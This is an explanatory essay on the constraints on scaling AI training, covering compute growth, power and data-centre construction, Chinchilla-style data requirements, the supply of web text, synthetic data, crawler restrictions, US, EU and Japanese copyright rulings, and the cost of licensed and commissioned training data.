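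Developers can also exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, which Google's newer system builds on, learners train separately for a number of steps before merging their results. Merging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic a hundredfold.

Training over the ordinary internet is much harder because home connections typically upload only about 60 megabits a second. Such runs are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that their organisers are unlikely to match the leading developers' compute this decade.

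### Electricity and construction

Developers still prefer one large site because it is simpler to run. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. The largest known in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do about 4.6×10^27 FLOP, nine times the total used to train Grok 4. A single run is unlikely to get all of that capacity, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users too.

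The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 6 million in January 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. Hyperion could do 1.1×10^28 FLOP in 90 days, but a training run would need 2.8×10^28 if training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level. A developer could make up the difference by training for longer, using several sites or doing more of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

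Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it. In its analysis of multi-site training, Epoch AI reports that US requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the US carry only 6–7 gigawatts over long distances.

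Companies get around the wait by generating their own power at first, as xAI did at its first Colossus site, or by building near power plants with spare capacity. One study found that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres that agreed to use less power for 22 hours a year. Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to slow the growth of training much, because developers can spread a run across sites that each have a few hundred megawatts available. That seems right for the next few years, provided multi-site training keeps working at larger scales.

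Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is more pessimistic about construction. A company can rent a small cluster almost at once, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want returns from one stage before they pay for the next. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

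Construction has so far gone faster than that article assumed. It dated Hyperion to late 2029 or 2030, at least a year and a half later than Epoch AI's current date. The article also mentions that xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Chip factories are harder to build quickly, because they depend on specialised machines that take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

### Why very long runs stop paying

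A developer can also get more computation from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. But a longer run has to start earlier to finish by the same date, so it uses older methods and chips.

Suppose a developer wants to finish on a fixed date, and each year of delay in starting multiplies what its money can achieve per day of training by *g*. A run of *t* years then achieves an amount proportional to

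*t* × *g*^(−*t*)

which is greatest when *t* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 35% more speed per dollar. That makes *g* about 4.05 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

By this formula, a twelve-month run achieves only 6% less than the best one. A three-month run achieves two thirds as much as the best one with about a third of the chip time, so a developer with other uses for its chips has good reason to stop well before nine months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be less than six months.

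On current trends, training times will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If training times then stop growing and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. To keep the old pace, developers would have to add chips to their runs faster, either by building clusters more quickly or by linking more clusters together. Both would use up the world's supply of chips sooner.

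### Can developers keep outgrowing the supply?

The largest developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which can continue only while others hold a large share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the world's total kept growing threefold, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

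Epoch AI published this illustration in May 2026 and measured slower growth in chip sales later that year. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two companies would reach 80% sooner, in about three years. They may not get that far because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, which would make it expensive to obtain. But companies can buy out one another's capacity, as Anthropic's deal to rent all of the first Colossus shows.

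Single training runs can grow more than this suggests. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have done about 5.4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest run for a while by moving chips from other work. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two even if investment slowed. But it would leave less capacity for users and for the experiments that have produced much of the recent progress.

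An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents could be available for a single run by 2030. If the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year from 15 million, it will reach about 590 million at the start of 2030. The forecast's range would then be 3% to 68% of the total, and no company is likely to obtain 68% for one run.

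Once developers' shares stop rising, their compute can grow faster only if chip production does too. If chips keep improving at the current rate, quadrupling compute each year would require 2.7 times as much spending each year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, which is roughly 7% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy, but it does not expect progress to stop otherwise. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, each generation would be faster than the last, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

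## How much data does training need, and is there enough?

A training run that uses as much compute as Grok 4's needs about 41 trillion tokens of text, according to the scaling law most developers start from. The public web has enough usable text for that. A run with about fifty times as much compute would need all of it, and developers of small or sparse models would run out sooner because they use more text for the same compute.

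### From compute to data

By the rule of 6, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Scaling laws predict which choice gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Ten times the compute then calls for a model more than five times larger but less than twice as much text. Starting from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, this law gives only about 2.2 trillion for a training run like Grok 4's. Lohn and Musser relied on this law and did not include a shortage of text among their three limits.

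For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate gradually, and training works best when the rate reaches its minimum just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and took their results for short training from the middle of long runs, when the rate was still high. This made small runs seem to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow slowly with compute. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues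 trained were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

To test the new law, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

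The law itself is a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when α*A* / *N*^α equals β*B* / *D*^β. The experiments gave nearly equal values for α and β. If the two are exactly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (*B* / *A*)^(1/α), whatever the amount of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to α of about 0.35 and *B* of about 2.85*A*.

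Applying this ratio to current models is a long extrapolation, since Grok 4 took about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute. If so, large training runs would need more text than the ratio implies.

### The data for a run like Grok 4's

At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of 6 becomes

tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

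For a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, that gives 41 trillion tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the text. A run of 2.7×10^28 FLOP would need 300 trillion tokens, a common estimate of the supply. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's training compute, it would reach that level around the start of 2028.

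The 2022 report's compute estimate depended heavily on the older law. At 20 tokens per parameter, the report's hypothetical GPT-4, with 17.5 trillion parameters, would need 350 trillion tokens and 3.7×10^28 FLOP, more than 900 times the compute that Lohn and Musser estimated.

### Why developers use more text than the law suggests

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A developer that expects many users will often train a smaller model on far more text, a practice called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

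*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) estimates the sacrifice from a curve fitted to the Chinchilla results. With *r* tokens per parameter and the same training compute, the loss rises by a fraction of about

0.023 × (ln √(20 / *r*))²

At 100 tokens per parameter, the model is 2.2 times smaller than the best one and its loss is 1.5% higher. At 400, it is 4.5 times smaller and its loss is 5% higher. A company that serves millions of people may well accept the higher loss to get a smaller model.

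Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, also need more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that as a model becomes sparser, the best total number of parameters rises but the best number of active ones falls. With fewer active parameters, the same compute covers more tokens. One forum analysis of charts in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) puts the best ratio of tokens to active parameters at three times the dense figure when an eighth of the parameters are active, and six times when a thirtieth are. Combining those multiples with the ratio of 20 gives the sparse cases below:

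| Tokens per active parameter | Case | Text for 5×10^26 FLOP | Compute at which the need reaches 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Dense, best for training | 41 trillion | 2.7×10^28 |
| 60 | Sparse, 1 in 8 active | 71 trillion | 9.0×10^27 |
| 100 | Dense, 5× overtrained | 91 trillion | 5.4×10^27 |
| 120 | Sparse, 1 in 30 active | 100 trillion | 4.5×10^27 |
| 400 | 20 times the Chinchilla ratio | 183 trillion | 1.4×10^27 |

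The case in the last row is common among open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, their ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent ones have reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Sparsity explains part of the rise. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists DeepSeek-V3 at 400 tokens per active parameter, but only 22 when all parameters are counted. The largest models probably stay closer to the best ratio for training because overtraining them is expensive. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, had 39 tokens per parameter.

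### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply of public human-written text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. They started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index and used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to estimate that a page holds an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each input, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

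Much of this text is too poor in quality to help. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10–40% of it after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Taking 20% of 510 trillion and multiplying by four gives about 400 trillion, the figure in the paper's main chart. In an article of the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The difference is small beside that interval, but it affects the article's widely quoted estimate that the supply is enough for a run of 5×10^28 FLOP. That estimate matches 400 trillion tokens, while 300 trillion would be enough for only about half as much compute.

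Both totals already include the gain from training on the same text more than once. The 300 trillion figure is based on perhaps 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, so a developer that can't repeat its data would run short much sooner.

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging two estimates. One continued the past growth of datasets, about 2.4-fold a year, from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other applied the square-root formula to projected compute. They put the chance that a single run would use the whole supply between 2026 and 2032 at 80%, with a median of 2028. Overtraining fivefold would bring the date forward to 2027, and overtraining a hundredfold to 2025.

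The original 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on an estimated supply of only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that repeating text in training does little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

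Later papers mostly build on the 2024 figures. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) repeats the date of 2028, or 2026 with heavy overtraining. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) assume that web text grows by 3% a year and pretraining compute grows fourfold. At those rates, new writing would barely delay a shortage.

### What recent models used

Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of training tokens. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page last updated in February 2026, collects many of these figures:

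| Model | Release | Training tokens | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 2,350 |
| Qwen 3 235B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | 950 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 710 |

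None of these models used anywhere near 300 trillion tokens, so the scenario in which extreme overtraining used up the supply by 2025 did not happen. The largest published total also stopped growing after April 2025, although the earlier trend would have taken it to nearly 60 trillion by mid-2026. Good text may be getting harder to find, or developers may have got more from reinforcement learning. The largest runs may also have used more text than any of these models, but their developers rarely publish the figure. Llama 4 Scout, for example, took only about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute by the rule of 6.

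If developers did use up the text, they could keep the dataset fixed and make the models larger. In the loss formula, the parameter term would keep shrinking while the data term stayed the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as increasing compute up to a hundredfold, with that compute split well between model size and data. Progress would then level off.

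### Repeating and filtering text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what repetition costs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, while another of the same size made a single pass through 178 billion. The first ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. From all their runs, they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

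effective tokens = *U* + 15*U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and sixteen are worth one pass over about 10.5 times as much. This multiple never exceeds 16, however many passes the model makes.

That formula is too generous at high repetition because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with single-pass runs on the same text. About a quarter of the repeated runs ended up worse than a single pass, nearly all of them where the model was large for its data and repeated it many times. A second pass was almost as good as new text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about

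2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes. At 20 tokens per parameter that is 5.5 passes, which makes the text worth about 3.3 times its size. This is near the bottom of the three-to-five range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

With a fixed collection of text, the best number of training passes also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Frontier developers would face the same limit if their models needed more text than the web could supply, though experiments on such small models can't show how far the decline continues.

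Different training methods can delay the damage. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best loss achievable with both changes. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but training one small model to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. A run like Grok 4's needs about 200,000 times as many tokens as they used, so the gain at that scale depends on extrapolation.

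Muennighoff and colleagues also tested filtering the text and adding program code, using models with 4.2 billion parameters and 84 billion training tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks improved when they kept only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted most accurately and trained on it about twice. Removing duplicated passages and repeating the rest four times did not help. Python code could replace up to half the text without lowering scores. The researchers suggest combining code, which doubles the supply, with four passes over the data, which quadruple it, to get eight times as many useful tokens. Much of that gain is no longer available to frontier developers because their datasets already contain code.

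### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Adding both to the indexed web would make the raw supply about four times larger. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, the added data would last about another year and a half, even if a language model learned as much from images and video as from text.

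There is some evidence that training on images helps a model learn from text, and vice versa, but it is not known how much image data can replace a given amount of text. Developers use both anyway. Moonshot, a Chinese company, made Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier model Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text. Messages and posts outside the searchable web could add around 2 quadrillion tokens, but they are hard to use because of privacy law and because rival companies own them.

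### Synthetic text and model collapse

Language models can generate text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But a model trained on such text can lose part of what its predecessor had learned, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Rare facts can disappear when models are trained on text written by other models. Suppose one human document in a million mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained on the second one's output. Over several generations, unusual material disappears and the text becomes more uniform. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues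 reported that repeated training on a model's own output had this effect.

The danger is greatest when synthetic text replaces human text entirely. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing the two reduced the problem, as did making the data more varied. Developers generally mix them:

- Microsoft's Phi-4 learned from a mixture that was 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages.
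- Arcee, an American company, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 17-trillion-token dataset of its Trinity Large.
- Nvidia had a Qwen model rephrase web pages in five ways for Nemotron 3 Nano, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

These models work despite being trained on large amounts of synthetic text. It is unclear how much human text the synthetic text replaces, because the developers changed many other things at the same time. Rephrasing adds few facts that were not in the original pages, so it is closer to repeating old text than to finding new text. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* adds that nobody can reliably check synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and that the language in synthetic text is less varied than people's.

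### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics, programming and games, a program can often check a model's answers, so the data for reinforcement learning don't have to come from people. AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself. AlphaGeometry, a later DeepMind system, learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic examples.

Checking answers keeps out many errors that would otherwise accumulate, but it provides little information per token. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the answer is, while in pretraining the model gets a correction at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore needs less text but a great deal of compute. It is also harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay, where no program can determine which answer is best.

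### Fields with little data to begin with

The supply of English web text matters little to someone building a model for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering a large web collection leaves roughly 100 million tokens for each. That is enough to train a model with about 7 million parameters in a single pass, 25,000 times smaller than GPT-3. In their experiments with that much text, the best results came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes. This cut the loss by more than half and took about 7,000 times as much compute, or about 21 hours on one H100. That is affordable, so the only shortage for these languages is of text.

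*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists medical data, mathematical text and high-quality code as scarce. Better training methods can help here too. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with repetition and averaging, and got better results than the usual method did with 73 billion. Hospitals keep most medical records private, and a rare disease may have few cases to record.

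Robotics has a different problem, because the web contains almost no record of the forces and joint movements involved in picking up a cup. People have to collect this data by operating robots or generate it in simulators. A robot running around the clock would record only 8,760 hours of data a year, and simulated objects don't always behave like real ones.

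## Who can obtain training data?

Anyone can download trillions of tokens of web text for free, but much of the other material developers want belongs to owners who can charge for it or refuse to sell it.

| Kind of data | What it costs | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Nothing to download, but filtering costs money and authors may sue | Anyone, unless a site blocks crawlers |
| Licensed archives | Thousands of dollars a book, or tens of millions a year for a large publisher | Developers that the owner will deal with |
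| Users' data on a platform | Little beyond the cost of running the service | Mainly the platform's owner |
| Material made to order | From about $25 to over $85 per hour of work | Anyone who can pay |

### How websites are closing to crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. The file has no legal force of its own, but the major search engines obey it.

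Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how many sites had begun to refuse use of their data for AI training. They sampled about 14,000 sites from three freely available text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all filtered from Common Crawl. The sample included the roughly 3,950 sites that supplied the most text and 10,000 drawn at random from those in all three collections. They used the Internet Archive to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

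In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the collections came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and among large news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google published names that sites could use to refuse AI training.

These totals exaggerate what any one developer lost, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only one organisation. Among the largest sites in C4, the shares differed widely:

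| Organisation barred | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google (search) | 1.0% |

Less famous developers were therefore better off than OpenAI, as long as they ran their own crawlers. Those who depend on Common Crawl, including most university researchers, lost as much as Anthropic did.

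Terms of service are stricter: sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use supplied 45% of C4's tokens, though Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms. If every developer obeyed them and the whole web were like C4, the supply of text would fall by 45%. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would bring a shortage forward by only about eight months. The mixture of text would change more than the quantity, because news sites, forums and social media are closing fastest, while company sites and online shops mostly stay open. New text is harder to get than old text. Anyone can still download C4, which dates from April 2019, but not this year's articles from a newspaper that has since barred crawlers.

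Enforcement has strengthened since the audit. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. More than a million existing customers had already chosen to block them. Cloudflare also began testing "pay per crawl", which lets a site set a price per page. A crawler that hasn't paid receives the price instead of the page.

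### What American courts have decided

In the United States, whether a developer needs permission to train on copyrighted text depends on whether the training counts as "fair use". A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to be fair. As of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled how fair use applies to AI training, according to Williams (2026), *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

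Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its training hurt their sales. He added that authors with better evidence could win such a case, since a model might flood the market with competing text. Both decisions depended on the evidence in the particular case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The US Copyright Office had similarly said in May that some training uses may be fair and others not.

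Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). A judge gave final approval in July 2026. The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). US law normally sets damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. Damages for the covered books alone could therefore have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion, so Anthropic paid about four times the minimum.

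The $3,000 per book was for pirating the books, not for training on them. Alsup also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, which it had done with millions of volumes. If buying and scanning a used book costs $10, the same 482,000 books would have cost less than $5 million.

### The first appeal

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence was a start-up whose software answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued it for copying Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries that editors write for each opinion. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that copyright protects 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

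*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Ross argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which served only to train the system. The court looked instead at the purpose of the training and found that it was the same as Westlaw's, to help researchers find relevant law. Ross also could have written its own training questions from ten million free court opinions. It used the headnotes because that was easier, and "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross had taken less than a tenth of a percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help its case because it had needed none of them.

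The decision is narrower than its novelty suggests, because Ross's system wrote no text and was meant to replace Westlaw. The headline of Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* quotes the court's own description. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect the reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

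A general chatbot serves many purposes besides those of the books it was trained on, so its developer can distinguish its case from Ross fairly easily. This is harder for the developer of a product that summarises the day's news in competition with newspapers.

### The New York Times case

That question is now before a federal judge in New York. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers have joined the litigation. Together they assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers argue that damages are due for each article. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion, more than 60% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, though the judge has already narrowed some claims.

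OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have asked the judge to rule, without a trial, that the copying was fair. The publishers reply that both training on articles and looking them up to answer questions serve the original purpose of delivering news, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They add that the companies' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalise without news articles. Ross lost on a similar point about whether the copying was necessary.

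The US government, library associations and several law professors have filed briefs supporting fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. It thinks training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the judge agreed, developers could keep training on old articles without paying but would need licences to show users new ones. The judge had not yet ruled on the motions in early November 2026.

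### The rules in Europe and Japan

European Union copyright law has exceptions for "text and data mining". Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis, including commercial analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online material must reserve it in a machine-readable form. Robots.txt can therefore matter more in Europe than in the United States. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey it. A separate exception, which owners cannot opt out of, lets universities and other research organisations mine works for scientific research.

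The AI Act also requires developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, which the court held went beyond the data mining that the exceptions allow.

Japan's law is more permissive. Since 2019 it has allowed anyone, including companies, to use copyrighted works for data analysis as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. Owners have no general right to opt out. This permission does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the owner, such as copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

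### What licences cost

Many developers buy licences anyway, to avoid lawsuits or to get material that crawlers can't reach. The parties seldom publish prices, so the best-known sums come from press reports:

| Buyer | Seller | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Google (2024) | Reddit, a discussion site | $60 million a year |
| OpenAI (2024) | News Corp, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits |
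| Microsoft (2024) | HarperCollins, a book publisher | $5,000 per book for three years |
| Amazon (2025) | *The New York Times* | $20–25 million a year |

Some of these payments are also for showing current articles to users, so they overstate the price of training text.

No developer could afford to license a whole training set at $5,000 per book. If a book holds about 100,000 tokens, that price works out to five cents per token, and the 41 trillion tokens for a run like Grok 4's would cost about $2 trillion. Developers license small amounts of valuable text and take the rest from the web.

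Money is also not always enough to obtain data, because an owner has little reason to sell its archive to a company that plans to replace it. Thomson Reuters told the court that it had refused Ross a licence before Ross obtained the headnotes through a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

### Data that companies already hold

The owner of a popular service collects text, images and video from its users without paying for each item. Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, Google has YouTube, and xAI has the posts on X. Outsiders can get some of this material only if the platform agrees, as Reddit did.

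Records of how people use AI products may be more valuable than posts. Longpre and colleagues compared the web text in training sets with what people ask chatbots to do and found that much of the text was a poor match for these requests. Conversations with chatbots show what users want and which answers they reject. In 2025 Anthropic began training on conversations from its consumer products unless the user opts out.

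*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how companies benefit from selling cloud services, models and office software together, because customers' use of one product provides data that improve the next. A newcomer cannot simply buy this advantage, because it needs the users first. But privacy law and contracts with business customers restrict which data the established companies can use, so the size of their advantage is hard to judge from outside.

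### Work made to order

When the data don't exist, developers pay people to create them. For Ross's small training set, contractors produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which they graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Longpre and colleagues paid people $25–30 an hour to label websites for their audit. If each memo took an hour at that wage, the set would have cost $625,000 to $750,000. Ross accepted on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

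Training current models requires more expensive human help, because the models already do well on questions that most people can answer. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for AI developers, said in late 2025 that it was paying its recruits more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour.

Developers also commission practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A task might consist of a copy of an office program, an assignment to complete in it, and a test that checks the result. In September 2025, the technology site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks over the following year.

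In principle anyone can hire the same experts, but a buyer can take a large stake in a supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, then one of the largest data-labelling companies. Some of Meta's rivals soon moved their work to other suppliers.

### What is available for nothing

People without money can start from Common Crawl, which has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Raw pages are full of menus, duplicates and spam, so most people use a collection that someone else has cleaned. Three of these collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, have each been downloaded at least 100,000 times. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, is much larger than those three, at 15 trillion tokens.

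By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 15 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 750 billion parameters. The training would take 6.8×10^25 FLOP, about three times the estimate for GPT-4. Renting the chips at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $130 million, assuming 40% utilisation. For anyone who can't afford that, access to chips will limit training well before the supply of free text does.

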